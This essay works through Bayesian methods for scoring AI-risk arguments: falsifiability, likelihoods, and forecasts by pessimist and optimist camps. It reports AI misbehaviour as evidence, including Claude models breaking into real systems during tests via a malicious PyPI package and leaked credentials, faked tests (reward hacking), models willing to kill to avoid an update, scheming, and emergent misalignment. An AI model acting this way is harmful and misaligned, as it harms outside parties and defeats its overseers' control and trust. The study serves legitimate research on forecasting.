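Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction above 50%, answered Barnett in the discussion under MIRI's strategy post. He argued that unfalsifiability is a symmetric relation between two theories. Calling theory X unfalsifiable is shorthand for saying that X and some rival Y make the same predictions, so Y is just as unfalsifiable. He said that someone who reasons "X is unfalsifiable, therefore not X" should instead say that they find X less plausible for other reasons, and that they expect no evidence to change their mind for now.

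Another commenter, Martin Randall, replied that falsifiability is not symmetric. For example, looking at the sky can contradict the theory that it is green or the theory that it is not green, but nothing can contradict the theory that it could be either. Randall preferred to keep the ordinary definition of falsifiability and suggested calling theories with the same predictions "indistinguishable".

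The two claims are easier to separate with an invented example about the probability that serious AI accidents will become rarer over the next five years.

| Model | Accidents become rarer | They do not | Catastrophe this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Optimist | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| Non-committal | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If accidents become rarer, the evidence favors both the pessimist and the optimist over the non-committal model by 1.6 to 1. If they don't, it favors the non-committal model over both by 2.5 to 1. The odds between the pessimist and the optimist stay the same either way, so Kokotajlo is right about that pair. A critic who marks the pessimist down for making no distinctive forecast has to mark the optimist down equally.

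Randall is right that the non-committal model is different. It can't lose more than one bit on this question to any rival, whereas the other two would lose 2.3 bits if accidents did not become rarer and a rival had been certain they wouldn't. The most a model can lose depends only on its own probabilities. Barnett's complaint that MIRI's researchers make no *novel* predictions is mostly about how two theories compare, so it applies to their opponents as well, unless he can show that the opponents risked a larger loss.

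Randall also gave an example of lopsided evidence. If Jesus returned tomorrow, that would refute people who say he never will, but another ordinary day does not refute people who say he will return some day. Kokotajlo answered that each ordinary day is still slight evidence against the believers, and that it adds up. The speed depends on how much probability the theory assigned to each period. Fifty years without an AI catastrophe would favour a risk of practically zero over a risk of 1% a year by only 1.7 to 1, but over a risk of 10% a year by 194 to 1. If a theory does not specify a probability for any period, uneventful periods do not count against it. Randall found claims of this kind in MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, which implied that an AI can be charismatic and can cure ageing. One charismatic AI would confirm the claim about charisma, but no number of uncharismatic AIs would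 refute it.

How testable a model is also depends on which rival model it is compared with. In the discussion under *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, the defender of the pessimists illustrated this with a cartoon of a dog in a burning room. People who warn that the fire will kill the dog have made many predictions that can be tested against the view that the fire will go out, but none that can be tested against the view that it will keep getting hotter and somehow spare the dog.

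Someone's overall estimate of the risk can depend heavily on which rival models they consider. Suppose a person gives 20% to a pessimist's model, 20% to an optimist's and 60% to a sceptic's, which predicts that AI progress will soon stall. The pessimist and the optimist both gave rapid progress an 80% chance, and the sceptic gave it 10%. If progress is then rapid, the pessimist's and optimist's models each rise from 20% to 42%. If the three models put the chance of catastrophe at 90%, 5% and zero, the person's overall estimate rises from 19% to 40%.

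Rapid progress can therefore make someone much more worried about AI without favouring pessimists over optimists. But it cannot raise this person's estimate above 47.5%, because the pessimist's and the optimist's models stay equally likely.

### Predicting the end without the path

According to Barnett, Yudkowsky answers the charge of unfalsifiability by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points. Barnett called this a cop-out that reverses the usual pattern in forecasting for no good reason. Other commenters gave examples where the later state is easier to predict.

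One example was a radioactive atom with a half-life of a minute. It has an even chance of decaying within one minute, but only about one chance in a billion billion of surviving an hour. This shows that an end can be more predictable than the path to it, but not that a theory of the end makes no predictions about the path. A rival physicist who thinks the half-life is ten minutes would still be 98% sure that the atom will decay within the hour, so the two theories nearly agree about the end. They disagree about the first minute, and a decay in that minute favours the shorter half-life by 7.5 to 1. Watching a thousand atoms for one minute would be enough to show which theory is right.

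The climate example has a similar limit, because a forecaster who finds a later date easier to predict still has a definite probability for the earlier one, which other people can score. A commenter said that people can predict the climate of 2100 but not the weather two months ahead. Barnett replied that this compares averages with single values, not late dates with early ones, and that the climate of 2040 is no harder to predict than that of 2100. The commenter then cited a projection that the Gulf Stream will collapse between now and 2095, most likely around the middle of the century. That gives it roughly a 60% chance of still flowing in 2040 and a 95% chance of having stopped by 2100. A forecaster who knew these chances would expect to lose 0.97 bits on the 2040 question and 0.29 on the 2100 question, so the later date is easier.

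Pessimists often use the example of a chess engine. Nobody can predict the moves of Stockfish 16, a program far stronger than any human, but anyone can predict that it will beat a human opponent. Barnett thought the analogy left too much out, including why humans and AIs would be in a zero-sum contest, why all humans should count as one player and all AIs as the other, whether the AI would want to win, and whether winning would mean killing everyone or just ending up with more resources. The chess example does support the claim that an AI much more capable than humanity would probably win if the two fought for control, but it has no bearing on whether they would fight.

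1a3orn, the critic who had asked for precise predictions about events before doom, compared pessimists to someone who predicts an asteroid impact. People would want to know where in the sky to look for the asteroid before they moved into underground bunkers. A commenter under MIRI's post added that an astronomer who predicts an impact can't predict everything about the asteroid, such as its colour, but can predict what follows from the theory, such as its position next month. Likewise, someone who knows that a nuclear war would kill billions must have a good idea of what a single bomb does.

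Another commenter objected that Leonardo da Vinci could foresee human flight from the fact that birds fly, without knowing what an aeroplane would look like. Barnett accepted that such reasoning can show that superintelligence is possible and might be dangerous, but not that it can support a probability of doom above 80%.

The arithmetic of averages supports Barnett here. Write $C$ for a catastrophe. Its overall probability is the average over all the paths AI development might take:

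$$P(C)=\sum_i P(\text{path}_i)\,P(C\mid \text{path}_i)$$

Suppose a pessimist is 99% sure that a catastrophe will happen but very unsure what will happen before it. Paths with only a 20% chance of catastrophe can then have a combined probability of at most 1.25%, even if every other path makes catastrophe certain. The pessimist must therefore be confident that the path of gradual fixes that Barnett and colleagues expect is either very unlikely or more than 20% likely to end in catastrophe.

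To justify this, the pessimist's model needs a mechanism that makes very different paths lead to the same outcome. Physicists have one for the atom, and one from thermodynamics for chemical reactions. Barnett accepted the chemical example because a reaction's final state is often easier to predict than the stages in between. But he said he had seen no compelling argument that AI development has a resting state that hardly depends on how people build the technology, let alone one in which everyone is dead.

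The model also needs support for its mechanism that doesn't come from the disputed path itself. An atom about to decay looks just like one that will last another hour, but physicists know the half-life from measuring many other atoms. Nobody has watched other civilisations build superintelligence, so a pessimist has to rely on theoretical argument or on evidence about parts of the mechanism, such as how training shapes motives. A pessimist who also predicts no early warning signs has to explain why none would appear, for example because an AI with hostile aims would behave well until it was strong enough to win.

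### What growing confidence implies

If nearly every path leads to catastrophe, finding out which path we are on can hardly change the probability of catastrophe. Pessimists who hold this view can't consistently say that watching AI develop has made them much more confident that catastrophe is coming.

The AI researcher Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, made a related argument in the discussion of MIRI's strategy. He said MIRI's researchers seemed to have become more confident in their theory over time. If observations caused this, they must have been more likely if the theory was true than if it was false, and different observations would have made the researchers less confident. In that case, the theory was testable all along, which Turner said people sympathetic to MIRI usually deny.

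Turner was applying a rule that Yudkowsky himself has called conservation of expected evidence: the probability you assign before a test must equal the average of the probabilities you might assign afterward, weighted by how likely each result is. If a pessimist was 60% sure of doom and became 80% sure when language models succeeded, the rule implies that the pessimist should have become less than 60% sure if they had failed.

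| Chance the pessimist had given to the success | Confidence in doom if language models had failed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 25% | 53% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 75% | 0% |

If the success of language models raised a pessimist's confidence in doom, their failure would have had to lower it, though by less if the pessimist had thought success unlikely. A consistent pessimist whose confidence rose from 60% to 80% because of the success could have given it at most a 75% chance beforehand. Someone who says that language models strengthened the case for doom, but can't say what would have weakened it, has made a mistake somewhere.

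A commenter replied that people can also learn by thinking. A mathematician, for example, can come to know a theorem without observing anything new. Turner agreed, and said the argument was only about confidence that came from empirical evidence. Pessimists can therefore reasonably say that their growing confidence came from better arguments, but then they should present those arguments and stop citing new AI systems as confirmation.

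Someone else listed observations that had made them more pessimistic, including their own failed attempts at the problem and the bad reasons other people kept giving for hope. They used these to make predictions, for example that researchers will continue to lack a clear theory of alignment. This prediction meets Turner's standard, since a clear theory would count against the pessimistic view. But if it came true, it would be only weak evidence against optimists, because many of them also expect no such theory and don't think developers need one.

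Pessimists may also have become more confident because progress ruled out a stall. In the example with three models, rapid progress raised the probability of the pessimist's model from 20% to 42%, and a stall would have lowered it to 6.5%. This update is consistent with Turner's rule, but it gives no reason to prefer the pessimist's model to the optimist's.

### Whether current AIs are evidence about later ones

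Defenders of the pessimists often say that today's systems reveal little about a future superintelligence. One commenter said that ChatGPT could be evidence against a prediction about self-improving superintelligence only if it was a good guide to how developers would build one. Another replied that future systems will also be neural networks, will need a lot of computing power at first, and will understand human concepts from early on.

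The behavior of current AIs is stronger evidence about later ones if the two are more likely to be alike in the relevant way. Suppose we test whether current AIs are friendly. If they resemble later AIs in that way, they have a 90% chance of being friendly in the test if later AIs will be safe, and a 20% chance if later AIs will be dangerous. If they don't, the chance is 70% in either case.

| Chance that current AIs resemble later ones | If current AIs are friendly | If they are not |
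|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5 to 1 for "safe" | 8 to 1 for "dangerous" |
| 50% | 1.8 to 1 for "safe" | 2.8 to 1 for "dangerous" |
| 10% | 1.1 to 1 for "safe" | 1.3 to 1 for "dangerous" |
| 0% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The discount applies equally to reassuring and alarming behaviour. A pessimist who puts the resemblance at 10% can dismiss friendly chatbots, but must also treat hostile ones as weak evidence. An optimist who regards good behaviour as strong evidence of later safety must take bad behaviour just as seriously.

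People can have good reasons to think that one kind of behaviour carries over to stronger systems and another doesn't. But they need to give those reasons before seeing the results, for the same reason that they need to state a range beforehand.

### Whether present data can settle the probability

A 2026 essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, calls a probability canonical if the available evidence would lead all reasonable scientific frameworks to about the same figure. The chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity is canonical, because routine observations of orbits provide direct evidence about it. The essay argues that the chance that AI will do so is not canonical, because models that predict doom and models that predict safety fit the history of AI so far equally well. The Bayes factor between them therefore stays near 1, and the estimate depends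 on the priors.

The essay argues that averaging over many models doesn't help, because frameworks disagree about which futures are simple. It compares a framework to a programming language, in which some ideas take a short program to write and others a long one. Ideas that need longer programs get lower priors. It offers two examples, only as illustrations: Yudkowsky's comparison of AI to an incoming asteroid, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of building AI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

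Suppose the prior odds of a group of dangerous models over a group of safe ones are 32 to 1 in one framework and 1 to 32 in the other. If the chance of catastrophe is 90% under the dangerous models and 5% under the safe ones, the frameworks' overall estimates are 87% and 8%. Ten bits of evidence for the safe models would lower these to 8% and 5%, so evidence that distinguished the groups could nearly close even a gap this wide. The essay's conclusion therefore depends on its claim that the evidence can't distinguish them.

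The essay's summary says that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged, which is not always true. If a pessimist's model puts the risk at 5% a year and an optimist's at 0.1%, twenty safe years favour the optimist's model by 2.7 to 1, and a hundred favour it by about 150 to 1. The odds would stay the same for a thousand years only if the pessimist's model assigned those years no more risk than the optimist's did, perhaps because it predicts a catastrophe only after someone builds a superintelligence, and nobody has yet.

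Some authors argue that survival is poor evidence of safety because nobody could have observed their own extinction. They call this effect on the historical record the "anthropic shadow". Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the claim that the effect biases estimates of catastrophic risk.

The essay also argues that new evidence can widen the disagreement between the frameworks. Suppose an AI system finds many zero-day exploits, ways of attacking software through flaws its makers don't know about. A pessimist concludes that the risk has risen because AI capabilities are growing faster than our ability to control them. An optimist concludes that the risk has fallen because the shock will prompt regulators to act in time. But the optimist's reading implies that new rules should follow. If the optimist gives new rules a 70% chance of arriving within two years and the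 pessimist gives them 30%, their arrival in that time favours the optimist by 2.3 to 1. By Turner's argument, if the exploits reassure the optimist, finding none should have made the optimist more worried.

In the discussion under the essay, a critic imagined aliens on a planet that no meteor had ever hit, who see a moon-sized one heading for them and can work out their chances from physics. The critic thought AI was similar, because people who argue about doom rely on models of algorithms, economics and politics, and everyday evidence bears on all of these. The essay's author replied that the aliens agree about how meteors work, whereas people dispute the mechanism in the case of AI. If both camps' models make the same predictions about the present, the Bayes factor is 1, and more computing power can't make up for the missing data.

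The reply assumes that the models predict the same present, which the critic denies. The author conceded that frameworks predict some things with different accuracy, but held that successful models are modular, so a camp can replace a part that fails and keep its conclusion about catastrophe. But a pessimist who adopts the optimists' account of training after its predictions have succeeded gets no credit for those predictions. And if the discarded account was the pessimist's reason for expecting alien motives, the conclusion about catastrophe loses its support.

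*‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* illustrates the critic's point with a parable. The spokesperson for a Ponzi scheme, which pays old investors with new investors' money, promises that everyone will get their money back with a large profit in two years. A doubter says the scheme might last that long or might collapse sooner. The spokesperson calls this warning unfalsifiable because it allows for both outcomes. Past payments can't settle the argument, because an honest fund and a Ponzi scheme both pay until the scheme collapses. But an auditor could settle it quickly by checking where the money is. Past payments are only one kind of evidence about the scheme, just as years without a catastrophe are only one kind of evidence about AI risk.

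The essay separately objects to defining an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, as some people do. No finite period of observation can establish that a loss is permanent, because humanity might still recover later. Two forecasters who try to make this definition precise will probably choose different tests, and so estimate the probabilities of different events. This is a good reason to ask about something more definite, such as whether any humans will be alive in 2100, but the objection doesn't apply to forecasts that already do so.

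The essay's remedy is for the camps to agree on precursors, events that would have to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. Suppose a pessimist gives this a 60% chance within five years and an optimist gives it 10%. If it happens, the evidence favours the pessimist by 6 to 1, and if it doesn't, the evidence favours the optimist by 2.25 to 1. The essay insists that both sides must also agree beforehand on which way the event should move their estimates. But the stated probabilities are enough to compare the two models, because the event would support the camp that gave it the higher probability, even if the other camp then called it a useful warning.

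## Turning a verbal argument about AI risk into likelihoods

Two camps can compare their models once each has given a probability for the same near-term event, but few people who argue about AI risk have done this. Most have argued in words, and those who offer numbers usually give the probability of the catastrophe itself, which nobody can score yet.

### Why an estimate of doom is not enough

Some philosophers estimate the probability of doom by breaking it into parts. *AI Survival Stories*, by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, starts from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific obstacles could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If such systems are built, their goals could keep them from destroying us, or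 people could reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

Doom requires all four of these protections to fail. The probabilities multiply, as in the seven-step catastrophe scenario, so if each protection has an even chance of failing once the ones before it have failed, the probability of doom is 1/16, or about 6%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had earlier listed premises that together imply a catastrophe, rather than protections that would each prevent one.

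Breaking up the estimate shows people where they disagree, but it doesn't give a probability for anything testers might see this year. The premises are about systems that don't exist yet, and Cappelen and his co-authors consider a period of a few thousand years. Two people could both put doom at 10% for different reasons. One is 90% sure that AI progress will hit a scientific wall, and expects nothing else to prevent doom. The other is certain that AI will become extremely powerful, and 90% sure that its goals will be safe. Rapid progress would surprise the first person but not the second, so we can't infer from their shared 10% how likely either of them thought it was.

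To get likelihoods, one has to estimate how probable an observation is if a given protection will hold and how probable it is if that protection will fail. Suppose a test result has a 30% chance if AI goals will turn out safe and a 45% chance if they won't. If doom requires four protections to fail, each with a 50% chance, seeing that result raises the probability of unsafe goals from 50% to 60%. If the result has no bearing on the other three protections, the probability of doom rises from 6.25% to 7.5%. The update depends on the 30% and 45% estimates, which someone still has to supply.

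### A procedure for supplying the numbers

1. Describe the observation so that people with opposite views would agree on whether it happened, and list the alternatives to it.
2. Fix the period and the type of AI system.
3. List the auxiliary assumptions, which are the added premises a general view needs before it implies anything about this observation.
4. For each hypothesis, ask for the probability of the observation under each combination of assumptions.
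5. Average these probabilities, giving each combination the weight it has under the hypothesis.
6. Repeat with the lowest and highest figures that informed people would defend, and report the range of Bayes factors.

If $E$ is the observation, $H$ the hypothesis and $A_1, A_2, \dots$ the combinations of assumptions, the averaging step is

$$P(E\mid H)=\sum_k P(A_k\mid H)\,P(E\mid A_k,H)$$

The observation can be hard to describe precisely. In emergent misalignment, for example, researchers train a model further on some narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and it starts misbehaving in unrelated ways. Studies often report this as a single misalignment rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the rate depends on who or what judges the answers, the cut-off for counting an answer as misaligned, and which prompts the researchers chose. Two models with similar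 rates can also misbehave differently. A pessimist who forecasts 20% and an optimist who forecasts 2% may just have different measurements in mind.

A tighter definition is possible. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each type of misbehaviour, with one misaligned answer per question, and put each question to a model 20 times. They count the misbehaviour as having emerged only if the extra training raised the share of misaligned answers by a statistically significant amount, and by more than harmless training does. Nobody has to decide afterwards whether the model seems worse. (The questions are a stand-in for how a model behaves in open-ended use, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.)

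### Alien drives, human drives and easy niceness

In an online supplement to their book, *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour:

- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed, faked legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- In a hypothetical scenario, nine out of ten models from several companies were willing to kill a human to avoid an update.
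- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on hard coding tasks by faking tests.
- xAI's Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

They say an "alien drives" theory predicts exactly this, unlike the theory that "it's easy to make AIs nice", which they attribute to AI companies. According to the alien-drives theory, training gives AIs strange motives that lead to helpful behavior under ordinary conditions but not under unusual ones.

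Barnett and colleagues answer that all six behaviours are distinctly human, even Grok's MechaHitler persona, because Hitler was a real person and wildly antisemitic. They conclude that every item fits a "human drives" theory better, and add that the behaviours are rare. S.K., a commenter who annotated their essay line by line, objects that GPT-4o and two Claude models share an obsession with spirals that is hard to explain and not much of a human drive. S.K. also notes that the prompt that reportedly triggered Grok's behaviour was only an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and almost no human would respond to that by playing MechaHitler.

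The two sides are comparing alien drives with different alternatives, so both could be right. Misbehaviour could be evidence for alien drives over easy niceness and also for human drives over alien ones. Barnett and colleagues also don't defend a version of easy niceness that these cases would count against. They name flattery and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) as the most plausible kinds of future risk, because existing systems already show them. These two behaviours cover at least two of the six items.

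I doubt that humanlike misbehaviour is much evidence either way about whether a model's drives are alien or human. Developers train these models on human text, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to imitate humans whatever their motives are. Humanlike misbehaviour would then be about equally likely with either kind of drive. That answers the point about Hitler, but it also means pessimists can't use Grok's outburst as evidence that its drives were alien rather than human.

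Carlsmith takes a position in between. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written when he was about to start a job at Anthropic, he finds it quite plausible that AI motives are alien. But he says that people who worry about alignment often "try to have the evidence both ways" by treating strange failures as evidence that alignment is hard, without treating good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easy. He also observes that when AIs have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so to finish a task or pursue a goal that humans can recognise. He had yet to see an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue for a goal that seemed strange. Such a case would help distinguish alien drives from human ones, unlike most of the six items.

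We can't assess the complaint about rarity without knowing how many chatbots were released. Suppose companies release 60, and each has a 10% chance of a notorious failure under easy niceness and a 30% chance under alien drives. A list of six failures might be complete or might omit others. If we know only that at least six chatbots failed, the evidence favours alien drives by just 1.8 to 1, because we would expect about six failures under easy niceness too. If we know that exactly six failed, the evidence favours easy niceness by about 1,000 to 1.

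Still, the rarity of failures counts against the theory that AIs have alien drives only if the theory implies that failures would be common. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs with alien drives to be helpful in typical cases, and don't say how often they expect failures in unusual ones.

### The break-ins of 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 alignment assessment covers four newer incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The incidents involved four different models and seven runs. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data in a fictional scenario and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

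In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was a legitimate target, partly because it shared the fictional company's name. An internal research model eventually realised that its surroundings were real and stopped.

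Anthropic found two faults, recklessness and biased reasoning. To test for bias, researchers showed individual pieces of output from Mythos 5's run to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time. The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the network was real. The model then mentioned the possibility more often but carried on about as often as before. It dropped its original plan only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between AIs and no goal beyond the assigned task.

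A year earlier, someone could have asked for forecasts of whether, by September 2026, a leading developer would report that its AI had broken into real outside systems during the developer's own tests, to complete the assigned task and without trying to conceal it. The alternatives are that no developer reports a break-in, or that the AIs in the reported cases hid what they did or pursued some other goal. For illustration, the probability of the first outcome might be 0.3–0.6 under alien drives, 0.2–0.5 under human drives and 0.05–0.2 under easy niceness. The lowest Bayes factor between two hypotheses is the first's lowest probability divided by the second's highest, and the highest is the first's highest divided by the second's lowest.

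| Comparison | Lowest Bayes factor | Highest Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Alien drives over easy niceness | 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 | 0.6/0.05 = 12 |
| Alien drives over human drives | 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 | 0.6/0.2 = 3 |
| Human drives over easy niceness | 0.2/0.2 = 1 | 0.5/0.05 = 10 |

For any figures in these ranges, the break-ins favour alien drives over easy niceness, by between 0.6 and 3.6 bits. People who accept the same ranges can still disagree about whether the break-ins favour alien drives or human ones. So Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly cite the break-ins against a company that had promised niceness would be easy, but not against Barnett and colleagues.

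Figures like these should come from the auxiliary assumptions, such as whether the developer's training sometimes rewarded the AI for completing tasks by unintended means, known as reward hacking. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some of its models try to escape their test environments more than others. In a simulation modelled on an incident at another company, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models attacked.

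Suppose there was a 60% chance that training had rewarded such behaviour.

| Hypothesis | If training rewarded it | If it did not | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien drives | 55% | 30% | 45% |
| Human drives | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| Easy niceness | 15% | 5% | 11% |

The Bayes factor for alien drives is then 4.1 over easy niceness and 1.3 over human drives. I used 60% in every row because the quality of a company's training tasks depends on the company, and none of the three theories predicts much about it.

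Anthropic left some tasks designed to teach models to respect boundaries out of Mythos 5's training, partly because staff found the resulting version more usable, and now regards that as a mistake. This gives some support to a defender of easy niceness who says, after the break-ins, that the training was obviously flawed. But if we allow for flawed training, we have to do so under every hypothesis. The likelihood then rises from 11% to 15% under easy niceness and from 45% to 55% under alien drives, so the Bayes factor falls only from 4.1 to 3.7.

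The observation also combines two results that point in opposite directions. Suppose alien drives gave a break-in a 75% chance, and gave an AI that broke in a 60% chance of not hiding it, for a combined 45%. Easy niceness could reach its 11% with a 12% chance of a break-in and a 90% chance of no concealment. Carlsmith's complaint applies here, because a pessimist who mentions only the break-ins can claim a factor of about 6, while including the lack of concealment lowers it to about 4.

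Later results should be scored too. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. Optimists who expect developers to find and fix faults can reasonably cite that drop, while pessimists can cite the fact that the newer models still took such actions in about a third of runs. Anthropic cautions, however, that the simulation actively tempts the models and that they were right to think it was fake.

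The evidence can also depend on which incidents the description covers, as a separate case shows. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Forecasters would have needed to decide beforehand whether the fake accounts count as concealment, since deceiving outsiders isn't the same as hiding from the testers. If they do count, including this case could reverse the direction of the evidence on concealment.

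*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated repeats of the AISI test, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar but less marked results, so a forecast about "leading AI systems" would have been a better test of the three theories than a forecast about Claude.

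### Hindsight, selective reporting and who sets the numbers

I chose all the probabilities for the break-ins after the event, so the Bayes factors show how the method works and are not evidence for anyone's view. Hindsight can also affect how we describe the observation. Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), when it regarded them as closer to operational failures because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. By September it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. A forecast that "an AI will act recklessly" might have resolved as "no" in July and "yes" in September, while "an AI will break into a real company's systems" would have resolved as "yes" both times.

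How rare the behaviour is depends on what one counts. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found the behaviour in seven runs, or one in 69 million, but many of those transcripts had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports it in nine of the 43 runs in AISI's test, or 21%. The alien-drives theory is mostly about unusual conditions, so the 21% figure is a better test of it, though the figure from the transcript search is more relevant to whether an ordinary user is in danger.

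People also find incidents only where they look for them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that most of their laboratory examples involve Claude because other developers barely check.

Suppose the probability of a break-in is 45% under alien drives and 11% under easy niceness. If a company would certainly find any break-in and reports none, that favours easy niceness by 1.6 to 1. If it had only a one-in-five chance of finding a break-in, the lack of a report favours easy niceness by just 1.07 to 1. Good news from a company that doesn't look is therefore very weak evidence, and optimists shouldn't count it at full value. A reported break-in favours alien drives by 4.1 to 1 in both cases, provided that the chance of discovery is the same under both theories. It might not be, since an AI that covers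 its tracks is harder to catch.

The remaining problem is who sets the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares named the easy-niceness theory to criticise it, and a critic who gets to assign it 5% will always beat it. The people who hold a view should set its probabilities, for the same reason they should set their own prior width. If nobody admits to holding a view, people outside the dispute should set its probabilities, or it should be left out.

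It would also help if each side filled in the figures for all three theories. If Soares put the probability of the break-ins at 60% under alien drives and Barnett put it at 20%, they would know they disagreed about what the theory implies and could argue about that before any results came in.

### What researchers expected before a result

Researchers have occasionally recorded expectations in advance. The best-known case is the original study of emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others published in 2025. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and not tell the user. On unrelated questions, the model sometimes gave malicious advice, praised Nazis or said that AIs should enslave humans.

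Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. According to Evans, quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the study, respondents saw a long list that mixed the real results with other plausible ones, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans called the exercise "a little survey" and said he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect.

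Hiding the real results in a list protects against hindsight, because respondents can't tell which answer the experimenters are hoping for. This precaution was soon useful. When a commenter on social media called the result unsurprising, Evans could reply that researchers had not expected it. Another commenter, Colin Fraser, said that he had predicted it and was still surprised. He had predicted that tampering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. The commentary describes this prediction as correct but gives him little credit for it, which is fair because many other results would also have fitted it.

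Bayes' rule requires probabilities, so it can't use ratings of surprise. A survey meant to compare pessimists with optimists would have to ask respondents for percentages and ask which camp they belong to.

It should also ask what each result would mean to them. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have predicted emergent misalignment and that it was possibly "the best AI news of 2025 so far", so crediting his theory with the result because it sounds alarming would get his view backwards. He reasoned that if training a model to write bad code makes it bad in general, then its good qualities must be tangled together, which could keep AIs useful for longer before they turn on us. He did not think this changed the final outcome.

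Later experiments have made the original finding harder to interpret. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect considerably more brittle than earlier work implied. Models had seemed to recover after seeing only a few good examples, but this was largely a side effect of differences in response length. *Position* (2026) argues that research on humanlike misalignment needs stronger evidence. In its experiments, models were trained on two sets of unusual but harmless preferences, and between 4.5% and 5.9% of their coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that used deliberately bad code. If harmless data can also produce misaligned answers, the original finding is weaker support for the idea that the model learned to be malicious from malicious examples. A good advance survey would have included a question about harmless data as well.

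Chen and colleagues have gone furthest towards collecting actual probabilities. Their benchmark has over 5,000 questions, each asking whether training a particular model on a particular dataset will increase a particular kind of misbehaviour. The forecasters, which are AI systems rather than researchers, can use only information available before the training. On a test set with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, leading models asked directly did no better than guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol got 48.8% right and Claude Fable 5 got 51.0%.

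A more elaborate method got 69.7% right. An AI rated the training data for signs of bad behaviour, and the method combined that rating with how often each kind of misbehaviour had emerged before. On the ordinary test set, where the answer was "yes" about 22% of the time, the method's Brier score was 0.134 (lower is better). Always predicting 22% would have scored about 0.17. The choice of training data mattered more than the model or the kind of misbehaviour.

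Pessimists and optimists could answer a few hundred of these questions. If a theory of AI drives helps predict what training does, the people who hold it should be able to score better than the forecaster who always says 22%.

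## Each camp as a mixture of models

Pessimists disagree among themselves about how AI would cause a catastrophe, and optimists disagree about why it won't. A result that counts against one pessimist's model can therefore support another's. To score a camp as a whole, we can treat it as a mixture, a hypothesis made of several models, each with a weight. A model's weight is the share of the camp's confidence that rests on it, and the weights add up to 1. If model $M_i$ has weight $w_i$, the camp's prediction is the weighted average

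$$P(E\mid \text{camp})=\sum_i w_i\,P(E\mid M_i)$$

Before the observation, the overall probability of a model is $P(\text{camp})\times w_i$. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the model's likelihood, $P(E\mid M_i)$. Adding up the results for all of a camp's models gives $P(\text{camp})\times P(E\mid\text{camp})$, so the odds between the camps change by the ratio of their averages:

$$\frac{P(\text{pessimists}\mid E)}{P(\text{optimists}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{pessimists})}{P(\text{optimists})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{pessimists})}{P(E\mid\text{optimists})}$$

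Dividing one model's result by its camp's total gives the model's new weight inside the camp:

$$w_i^{\text{new}}=\frac{w_i\,P(E\mid M_i)}{P(E\mid\text{camp})}$$

### One observation, two updates

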